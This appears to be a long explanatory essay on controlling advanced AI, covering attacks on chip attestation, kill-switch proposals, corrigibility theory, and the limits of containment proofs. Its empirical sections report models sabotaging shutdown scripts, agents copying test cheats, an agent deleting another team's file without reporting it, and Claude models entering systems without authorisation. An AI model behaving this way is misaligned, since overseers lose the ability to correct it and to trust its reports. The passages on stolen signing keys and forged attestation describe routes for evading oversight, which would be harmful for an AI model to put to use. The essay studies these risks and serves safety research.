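In 2025, academic teams also attacked confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it and uses signed attestation reports to show that the protection is on. They placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. One attack, TEE.fail, recovered keys that processors use to sign these reports, so an attacker could forge a report for a machine that lacked the protection.

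The implications for AI chips depend on who the attacker is. A company or government that owns the building has time to take its servers apart, so attestations from there need to be backed by tamper-proof enclosures or inspections. An attacker might also use one stolen key to produce many false reports until somebody noticed and revoked it, which weakens the argument that attackers would have to repeat their work thousands of times.

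To carry out the physical attacks, an AI acting over the internet would need a person to fit the device, which is possible but slower and riskier than sending data. I would therefore not treat these attacks as the main danger to an off-switch for a runaway AI. Flaws in signed firmware and thefts of keys from an office network look more serious, since an AI could exploit those from anywhere.

### What the protections would miss

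Chips already in use are the most immediate problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current hardware lacks these mechanisms and that engineers can't add them later unless the right firmware is already installed. An evader could also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones. Petrie is more hopeful about chips like the H100 and suggests that governments could require a firmware update or make it a condition of future purchases.

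The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is also less reassuring than it seems, because it covers only the time until older chips no longer matter for building the most advanced models. Those chips would still run smaller models for years afterwards, and smaller models keep getting better.

AI agents running on licensed chips can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's own facilities, which would surely have had valid licences. A guarantee processor might have been able to enforce a rule about monitoring, but it couldn't have determined the agents' purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for security flaws, where the calculation is much the same whether somebody wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

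Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key can disable all the chips that depend on it. The usual remedy is to divide the authority. If nine regulators each hold a key and any six must sign a licence, a thief needs six keys, but any four regulators can stop the chips by refusing to sign. This makes it easier to stop the chips than to keep them running, which is what people want in an emergency. It also lets an attacker who disables four offices cause a shutdown.

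Governments could abuse the same power against a rival country or a company they disliked. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system of control would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve every rule, and that chips could contact landmarks anonymously so that nobody could single out a particular chip. A version that only verified claims would avoid most of the danger, but it could not serve as an off-switch.

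*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours chips that deactivate when somebody moves or tampers with them. It accepts that such features won't be perfectly secure and presents them as a supplement to export controls. Imperfect security is good enough for export controls, which succeed if they catch most smugglers. Containing an AI that needs only one unlicensed place to run would require much stronger security.

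### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement that the company's chips do not and should not contain kill switches. Nvidia was under pressure from some American politicians, who wanted tracking features, and from China's internet regulator, which had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips already had them, according to PC Gamer.

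Reber's main objection is that any control that lets an official disable a chip is also a target for everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes him calling such controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". The potential damage is large because Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. Reber cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it.

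He also distinguishes hardware controls from software such as the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises his point that users can turn the software off and its maker can repair it, while a flaw in the hardware is permanent.

The proposals address some of these objections. Reber objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas flexible guarantees would have a published design that anyone could audit. Expiring licences don't need a stop command that a hacker could send, and the chip checks licences with a public key, so it holds no secret that a thief could use to forge licences. Petrie and colleagues also keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Regulators could exempt medical scanners and other small devices,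 because the concern is about large clusters.

But the objection about permanence is a good one, and it applies most to the strongest design. Petrie builds the regulators' public keys into the circuit to prevent tampering, so nobody can replace them if a thief gets the private keys. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage without removing the problem. Controls in updatable firmware are easier to repair, but they give an attacker more to exploit. The underlying disagreement is about whether a flawed off-switch is a worse risk than no off-switch, which depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is.

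### The law and the products

The main American bill on hardware protections is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes it and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but it looked likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

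The Chip Security Act is about smuggling. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether somebody has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic inspections would satisfy this definition, and that an owner with advance warning could move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports this reading. The mechanism wouldn't have to stop a chip from running, so the Act could become law without creating any off-switch.

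In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that they were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster says it never put anything in writing. The H100 prototype suggests that the basic technique is feasible.

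Some of the components are on sale. The H100 has secure start-up and protection against old firmware. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers can decline to use it, so it would not restrain an owner who wanted to hide something. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing location checks based on reply times, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

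Nvidia has restricted its chips before, limiting the use of some of them for mining cryptocurrency in 2021. Petrie thinks expiring licences would probably be simpler to build, since the chip wouldn't need to detect what kind of work it was doing. Nvidia can clearly sell hardware that blocks certain jobs, but a regulator's licence would give someone outside the company the power to decide.

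## Protections built into the algorithm

Hardware can restrict what an AI is able to do, but a chip with a valid licence will still run a harmful program, and what an AI attempts within the hardware's limits depends on the AI itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the danger into two premises: superintelligent agents might become able to take power from humanity permanently, and they might be motivated to do it. Many people find the first premise silly. Carlsmith asks them to judge the second separately, because if they are wrong about the first, everyone will be counting on the AIs not to use that power. Protections in the algorithm address the second premise, and most of them are what Bostrom calls motivation selection.

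### Asimov's laws

The most famous proposal of this kind comes from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which robots are given three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let a person come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

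To program the First Law, an engineer would need a test that can decide whether any action, in any situation, counts as harm. Asimov supplies no such test, and neither does the ordinary meaning of the word. A surgeon cuts people open, but most of us don't call this harm because we compare the operation with what would happen without it. That comparison requires a prediction and a way to weigh pain against years of life and the patient's wishes. In another Asimov story, "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts disappointment as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, which leaves them much worse off.

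The First Law is even harder to apply because almost any action has some chance of hurting somebody. If any chance counts, the law forbids a robot ambulance driver from setting off, because it might hit a pedestrian, and from staying parked, because the patient might die. The designers would have to choose how much risk is acceptable and how to trade one person's risk against another's, and those choices would determine the robot's behaviour far more than the law itself.

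The order of the laws matters even more for keeping control than the missing definition of harm. Obedience ranks below preventing harm to humans, so a robot that expects its own shutdown to lead to harm must refuse to shut down. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy follow the laws but quietly take decisions away from people, because they expect people to harm themselves otherwise. A better definition of harm wouldn't prevent this loss of control as long as the machine itself applies the definition.

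### Why an agent would resist shutdown

A corrigible system has to accept correction even when its own judgement is against it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for such a system. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. If safety measures break, it should repair them or at least report the failure. When it modifies itself or builds new agents, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

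Most goals give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. In the standard model of a rational agent, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Suppose a delivery robot scores one point per parcel. It will deliver 50 parcels if people switch it off at noon and 100 if it runs until evening. Blocking the off-switch can therefore gain it up to 50 points.

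Russell's case against relying on the off-switch doesn't depend on AIs having a self-preservation instinct, so it applies even if Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is right that they have no reason to develop one unless people build it in. The same reasoning covers changes to the goal. An agent that wants parcels delivered expects to deliver fewer of them if somebody changes its goal, even if it knows that its programmers intended a different goal all along. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without any unusual assumptions about agents.

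Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for deception and for blocking its off switch would merely lead it to look for ways to influence people that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compare this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when people press the button, but the size of the reward must be set carefully. Suppose normal work earns the agent a reward of 10, people press the button half the time, and the agent receives c for shutting down. The agent can deceive people so that they press only 10% of the time, but doing so reduces its reward by 1.

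honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Deception is worth more to the agent than honesty if c is below 7.75. But the agent could also spend that 1 on alarming people, so that they press the button 90% of the time. This is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more than honesty if c is above 10.25. With c that high, an agent might deliberately cause damage so that somebody presses the button.

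Any payment between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe in this example. The range narrows as the cost of manipulation falls, and if manipulation costs nothing, only a payment of exactly 10 is safe. A superintelligence could presumably manipulate people at very little cost.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would treat this as a minor obstacle and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

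In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment adjusts itself to the situation. Let U_N be the agent's normal goal, U_S a goal that rewards shutting down properly, and a the action the agent takes before people decide about the button. The agent then maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

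The first term of f adds the value the agent expected to gain by continuing, and the second subtracts the value it expects to gain from shutting down. The expected value is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down once somebody presses the button, because nothing it does afterwards can change f.

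This improves on a fixed reward, but it fails in two ways. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It has no reason to do the slight extra work of making the machines halt when somebody presses the button, because f makes up for any shutdown that goes badly. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would accept any loss in U_S for even the smallest gain in U_N. This may be the more serious failure for an AI on the internet, since an off-switch is of little use if it doesn't work on the copies and programs the AI has made.

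The other failure is that the agent may arrange for its own button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value given "not pressed" then rises to 10, and f gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people will press the button.

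Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they consider the failure with the machinery harder to fix. They also point out that nobody has defined shutting down. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely would require parts of the agent to run for days.

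In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) solves the related problem of how to stop an agent from manipulating the process by which it learns its values. The solution is complete for agents that hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions, though Armstrong concedes that this requirement may be too restrictive.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, considers an agent that is unsure what people want. Such an agent has a reason to let people decide whether to switch it off, because their decision gives it information it lacks.

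Suppose an action is worth +10 to people with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let an overseer choose.

acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The difference of 2 is the expected harm that the overseer prevents. Now let the overseer be wrong with probability e, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is worth

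0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

which falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. At that point an agent that cares about nothing except people's interests does better by ignoring them.

Delays, like errors, can make the agent stop deferring to its overseer. If waiting for a perfect overseer reduces the payoff by w, deferring is worth 9 − w, and the agent stops deferring when w exceeds 2. The effects of delay and error add up, so if the overseer also errs 10% of the time, the agent stops deferring when w exceeds only 0.9.

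A system's speed therefore affects its incentives as well as people's ability to respond. If each hour of waiting lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, it will accept a review of at most four hours. A faster system could do more in those four hours, so it loses more by waiting and will accept only a shorter review. If people take longer than that to respond, the system has a reason to act without them.

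The agent's confidence has an even stronger effect. If the agent estimates a probability q that its action is harmful, an overseer can prevent an expected harm of 20q.

| Agent's estimate q | Acting | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Largest error rate it tolerates | Largest waiting cost it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% | 6 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% | 2 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | 0.2 |
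| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The last row should describe a superintelligence, which would be sure of most things and would find people slow and unreliable. If its confidence is justified, people lose nothing when it proceeds. But q is the system's own estimate, so a system that is confidently wrong would produce the same figures as one that is confidently right, and the protection is weakest when people need it most.

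Soares and colleagues had raised a version of this objection two years earlier. In their example, an agent has the task of maximising people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It will learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself, which is what its programmers got wrong.

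### Later proposals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. People often can't. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music is usually still torn after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather make eight paperclips than six before a shutdown on Monday, but it would have no preference between making six before a shutdown on Monday and making twenty before a shutdown on Friday. It would therefore have no reason to use resources to delay its shutdown.

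In 2024, Thornley and several colleagues tried this on simple agents in small grid worlds, where an agent could collect coins and delay its own shutdown. The reward shrank whenever the agent repeated a run length. The agents learned the best strategy, which was to vary the length at random and collect coins effectively whatever the length.

The proposal assumes that this pattern would persist in a far more capable system and extend to gambles over when the shutdown happens, but neither is obvious. An agent with gaps in its preferences can turn down sure gains, which could push the agent, or a developer who wants better results, to fill the gaps.

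*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the AI's ultimate goal. An AI that escaped human control could then reach its own off-button and would press it, so the goal also works as a tripwire. The drawback is that the AI has reason to frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. They may be right about a system that can easily reach the button, but one that can't reach it and has an internet connection could frighten people quite badly.

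Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an agent five separate scores in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). In order of priority, they measure deference to people, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact on the surroundings, and the task itself. The scores are weighted so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the whole task is worth at most 1 point and the smallest failure of deference loses 100 points, success at the task can never justify disobedience. The scheme resembles Asimov's laws, except that deference comes first, where Asimov put the rule against harming people.

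Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. He extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, the case where utility indifference failed. The proof assumes the system has learned each of the five scores to within a small error and comes close to maximising their weighted sum. Nobody can yet check either assumption in a large neural network, and defining a score for truthfulness or low impact raises some of the same problems as defining harm in Asimov's laws.

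### What developers build into current models

Today's leading models contain none of these constructions. Their developers adjust billions of weights until the model's output scores well, and don't write goals or rules into the code. Developers can still influence what the model learns through the behaviour they reward, the text they train it on and how resistant they make it to later changes.

Anthropic uses a written document for the first of these. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly explains to the company's general-access models why they should act in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These rules restrict only the model's own actions. Unlike Asimov's robots, the model has no duty to prevent the harm by any means available, so it can always comply by refusing.

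When its model's aims conflict, Anthropic wants the model to generally put safety first and ethics second. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The model may object or decline to take part, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way. These rules describe corrigibility in plain English, without a utility function. A model that understands the reasons for them may apply them sensibly in cases nobody foresaw, but it may also find reasons to make an exception.

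Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text useful for biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. A system with an internet connection can look up whatever its developers left out, and a superintelligence might work it out unaided.

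Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a safeguard from people who have the model's weights. In a method that Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described in 2024, the developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model to restore a harmful ability, then adjusts the original so that this attack works less well. Their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data differently, could defeat defences of this kind. The method is useful against careless tampering, but it mostly just delays a determined attacker or an AI that retrains a copy of itself.

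### Why training does not fix behaviour

Ordinary software follows a programmed rule every time its condition is met, whereas training only makes a behaviour more likely in situations like those in the training data. Different internal causes can produce the same good behaviour in those situations. One model may refuse to sabotage a test because it has learned not to sabotage things, and another because sabotage tended to get caught. Both score equally well while they are monitored, but the second may sabotage a test when it is not.

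If failures are independent, a model that follows a rule in 99.9% of its decisions has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a violation. An agent that works for several days could easily make that many.

In practice, the failures aren't independent. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check, and they shared a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% copied it, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

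The habit also carried over to new work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. This required no change to the weights. OpenAI's agents had picked up goals from one another in the summer, and Vaid's experiments suggest this wasn't a fluke. They also make average failure rates less reassuring, because a superintelligence would probably run as many copies that exchange messages, and one bad copy could influence the others.

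Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. The models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in earlier documents but had not managed to train them out.

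The training process is prone to accidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had directly trained a production model on misaligned behaviour, repeatedly trained on transcripts of AIs that faked good values, and given the grading process access to the models' written reasoning. The last mistake can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it harder for monitors to catch a model planning something bad.

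### Tests of shutdown compliance

Palisade Research, which ran the self-copying experiments, has also tested whether models let people switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model had enough access to disable the shutdown script and finish the problems.

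Several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown script even when instructed not to. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and reached 97% in the worst case. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

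Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that the models wanted to survive, but much weaker evidence against the argument of Soares and colleagues, which does not assume a wish to survive, only a task that the shutdown would interrupt.

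In 2026, Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot dog. A language model had to make the robot patrol a room, and could see and edit the robot's code. When a person pressed a shutdown button, the model interfered in three of ten trials with the real robot and in about half of the simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour isn't limited to maths problems.

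A failure in these tests is more informative than a pass. If a model disables a shutdown script to finish some arithmetic, its training hasn't made it stop reliably. A pass is weak evidence about a far more capable system, which could be complying only while resistance was pointless, like Bob in his trial as mock dictator.

### How often models cheat

Cheating on ordinary tasks is easier to measure, and it matters for control because a model that cheats has put its score above what people wanted. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%. AISI is concerned about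 both the cheating itself and its effect on the measurements, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

In December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

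| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 also did much better than Opus 5. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal, and some have either put far more effort into it than others or been luckier. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

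A low rate on this test doesn't make a model safe in other respects. Gray Swan tested how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and Google's newest models were among the strongest.

Any such rate would also be harder to trust for a far more capable system, because graders can count only the cheating they recognise. As models get better at cheating, the measured rate could fall while the true rate rises, and no one could tell from the measured rate alone whether cheating had become rarer or harder to detect.

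### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

A developer that wants to show its models are safe therefore needs an argument as well as test scores. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 2026, rates the risk as low.

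Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities to do harm covertly, and very unlikely that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If one did exist, the company thinks its other measures would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So for the most worrying case, the new argument depends more on the problem being absent than on anyone's ability to stop it.

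METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

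The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. These limits give little reason to discount the criticism, since Anthropic had a strong incentive to supply better evidence if it had any.

Their conclusion offers almost no reassurance about a superintelligence. If a model is safe because it isn't capable of catastrophic harm, it becomes less safe as its capabilities improve. Anthropic itself warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

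The transition may also come sooner than people expect. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data and again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI sped up the development of its successors, developers would have less time to stop relying on models' limited ability for safety and build protections that work on capable systems.

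## Whether a general test for harmful programs is possible

A developer who can't rely on a capable system's training could instead check every program the system wants to run. A perfect checker would read each program, work out whether running it would harm anybody, and block it only if it would. The checker would be a built-in protection because no person would have to react. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that nobody can write such a checker. Their proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests.

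### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that keeps adding one to a positive number until the result is negative never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

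In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose somebody had written one, called Halts(P, x), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program P stops on input x. Anyone could then write another short program:

Contrary(P): if Halts(P, P) is "yes", run forever; if it is "no", stop

A program is text, so it can be the input to another program or to itself. If we run Contrary on its own text and Halts reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Halts reports that Contrary will run forever, it stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

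In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No program can correctly decide whether every program has such a property. For example, no general test can determine whether a program accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about the program's text, such as its length. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and that people may still settle the question for a particular one.

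### The proof line by line

Alfonseca and colleagues split the perfect checker into two functions. In their notation, R is the AI's program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world.

Harm(R, D): TRUE if running R on D would harm people, otherwise FALSE

Control(R, D): if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, block R; otherwise let R run

Harm has to finish in a finite time and mustn't hurt anyone while it works. Control depends entirely on Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm is impossible. It does this with a specially constructed program, which takes any program T and any input I:

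HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I; then run HarmHumans()

HarmHumans() is a routine that certainly harms people. T runs in isolation and can't affect anything outside the computer, so HaltHarm does harm only if T stops and the computer reaches the second instruction. The table shows what happens for three choices of T.

| T | Does T stop? | Correct value of Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Count down from ten | Yes | TRUE |
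| Start at one and add one until the number is negative | No | FALSE |
| Search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

The third program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it or found an exception below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle (2026) built a program like this in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and tested it for up to a million steps. It did nothing forbidden, but that is no evidence about what it would do later.

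A perfect test, Harm, would correctly decide whether any program would harm humans when run on a given input. The program HaltHarm takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I and, if T stops, goes on to harm humans. Harm would return TRUE for HaltHarm if T stops on I and FALSE if it doesn't. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. It could also be used to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that can be restated as whether some program stops.

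This proof is about the collection of all programs, but a superintelligence is only one program. The proof does not apply to a chess program, for example, because a chess program never runs HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program, and that its input can include any program. They also assume that its programming language contains an operation that harms people. From this they conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem.

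The paper uses "containable" in an unusually demanding sense. A control strategy has to stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A sealed room without a network connection would not meet this definition even if nothing ever got out, because it would also block harmless actions.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and every input. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. For one program with one input, either a procedure that always answers TRUE or one that always answers FALSE must be correct, even if nobody knows which. A question can be undecidable only when it covers infinitely many cases.

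Fox objects that Alfonseca and colleagues haven't settled whether containment is undecidable. Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, and containment may also depend on how the program computes it. A program could write a secret into memory, where somebody might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless output. Fox also thinks intelligence depends partly on speed, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if every reply took a year.

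This is a fair criticism of a further claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that no general test can recognise a superintelligence, because that claim relies on Rice's theorem. Their proof about harm doesn't use the theorem, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. The proof's construction even works for Fox's example, since a program that runs T and then writes the secret into memory leaks the secret only if T stops.

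Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it stops or repeats a state. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that nobody could carry out this check on a real machine. Just 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, and a real machine has billions of bits.

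A time limit also makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the program in isolation for the whole period. But Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than that. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction arrives before the time limit, it is wrong. A perfect check of a program that runs for three days could therefore take about three days, which is a serious delay for a system whose usefulness depends on its speed.

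### Tests that are occasionally wrong

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people deal with other unsolvable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate answers. For containment, they say, the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They add that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and without great harm, but they doubt that this experience carries over to superintelligence. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, concludes that effort should go into detecting and limiting unexpected behaviour rather than into perfect control.

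An error rate is an average over a collection of programs, so it depends heavily on which programs are included. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a checker that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. With 32 steps it missed 0.2%, and with 128 steps it missed no unsafe programs of any length.

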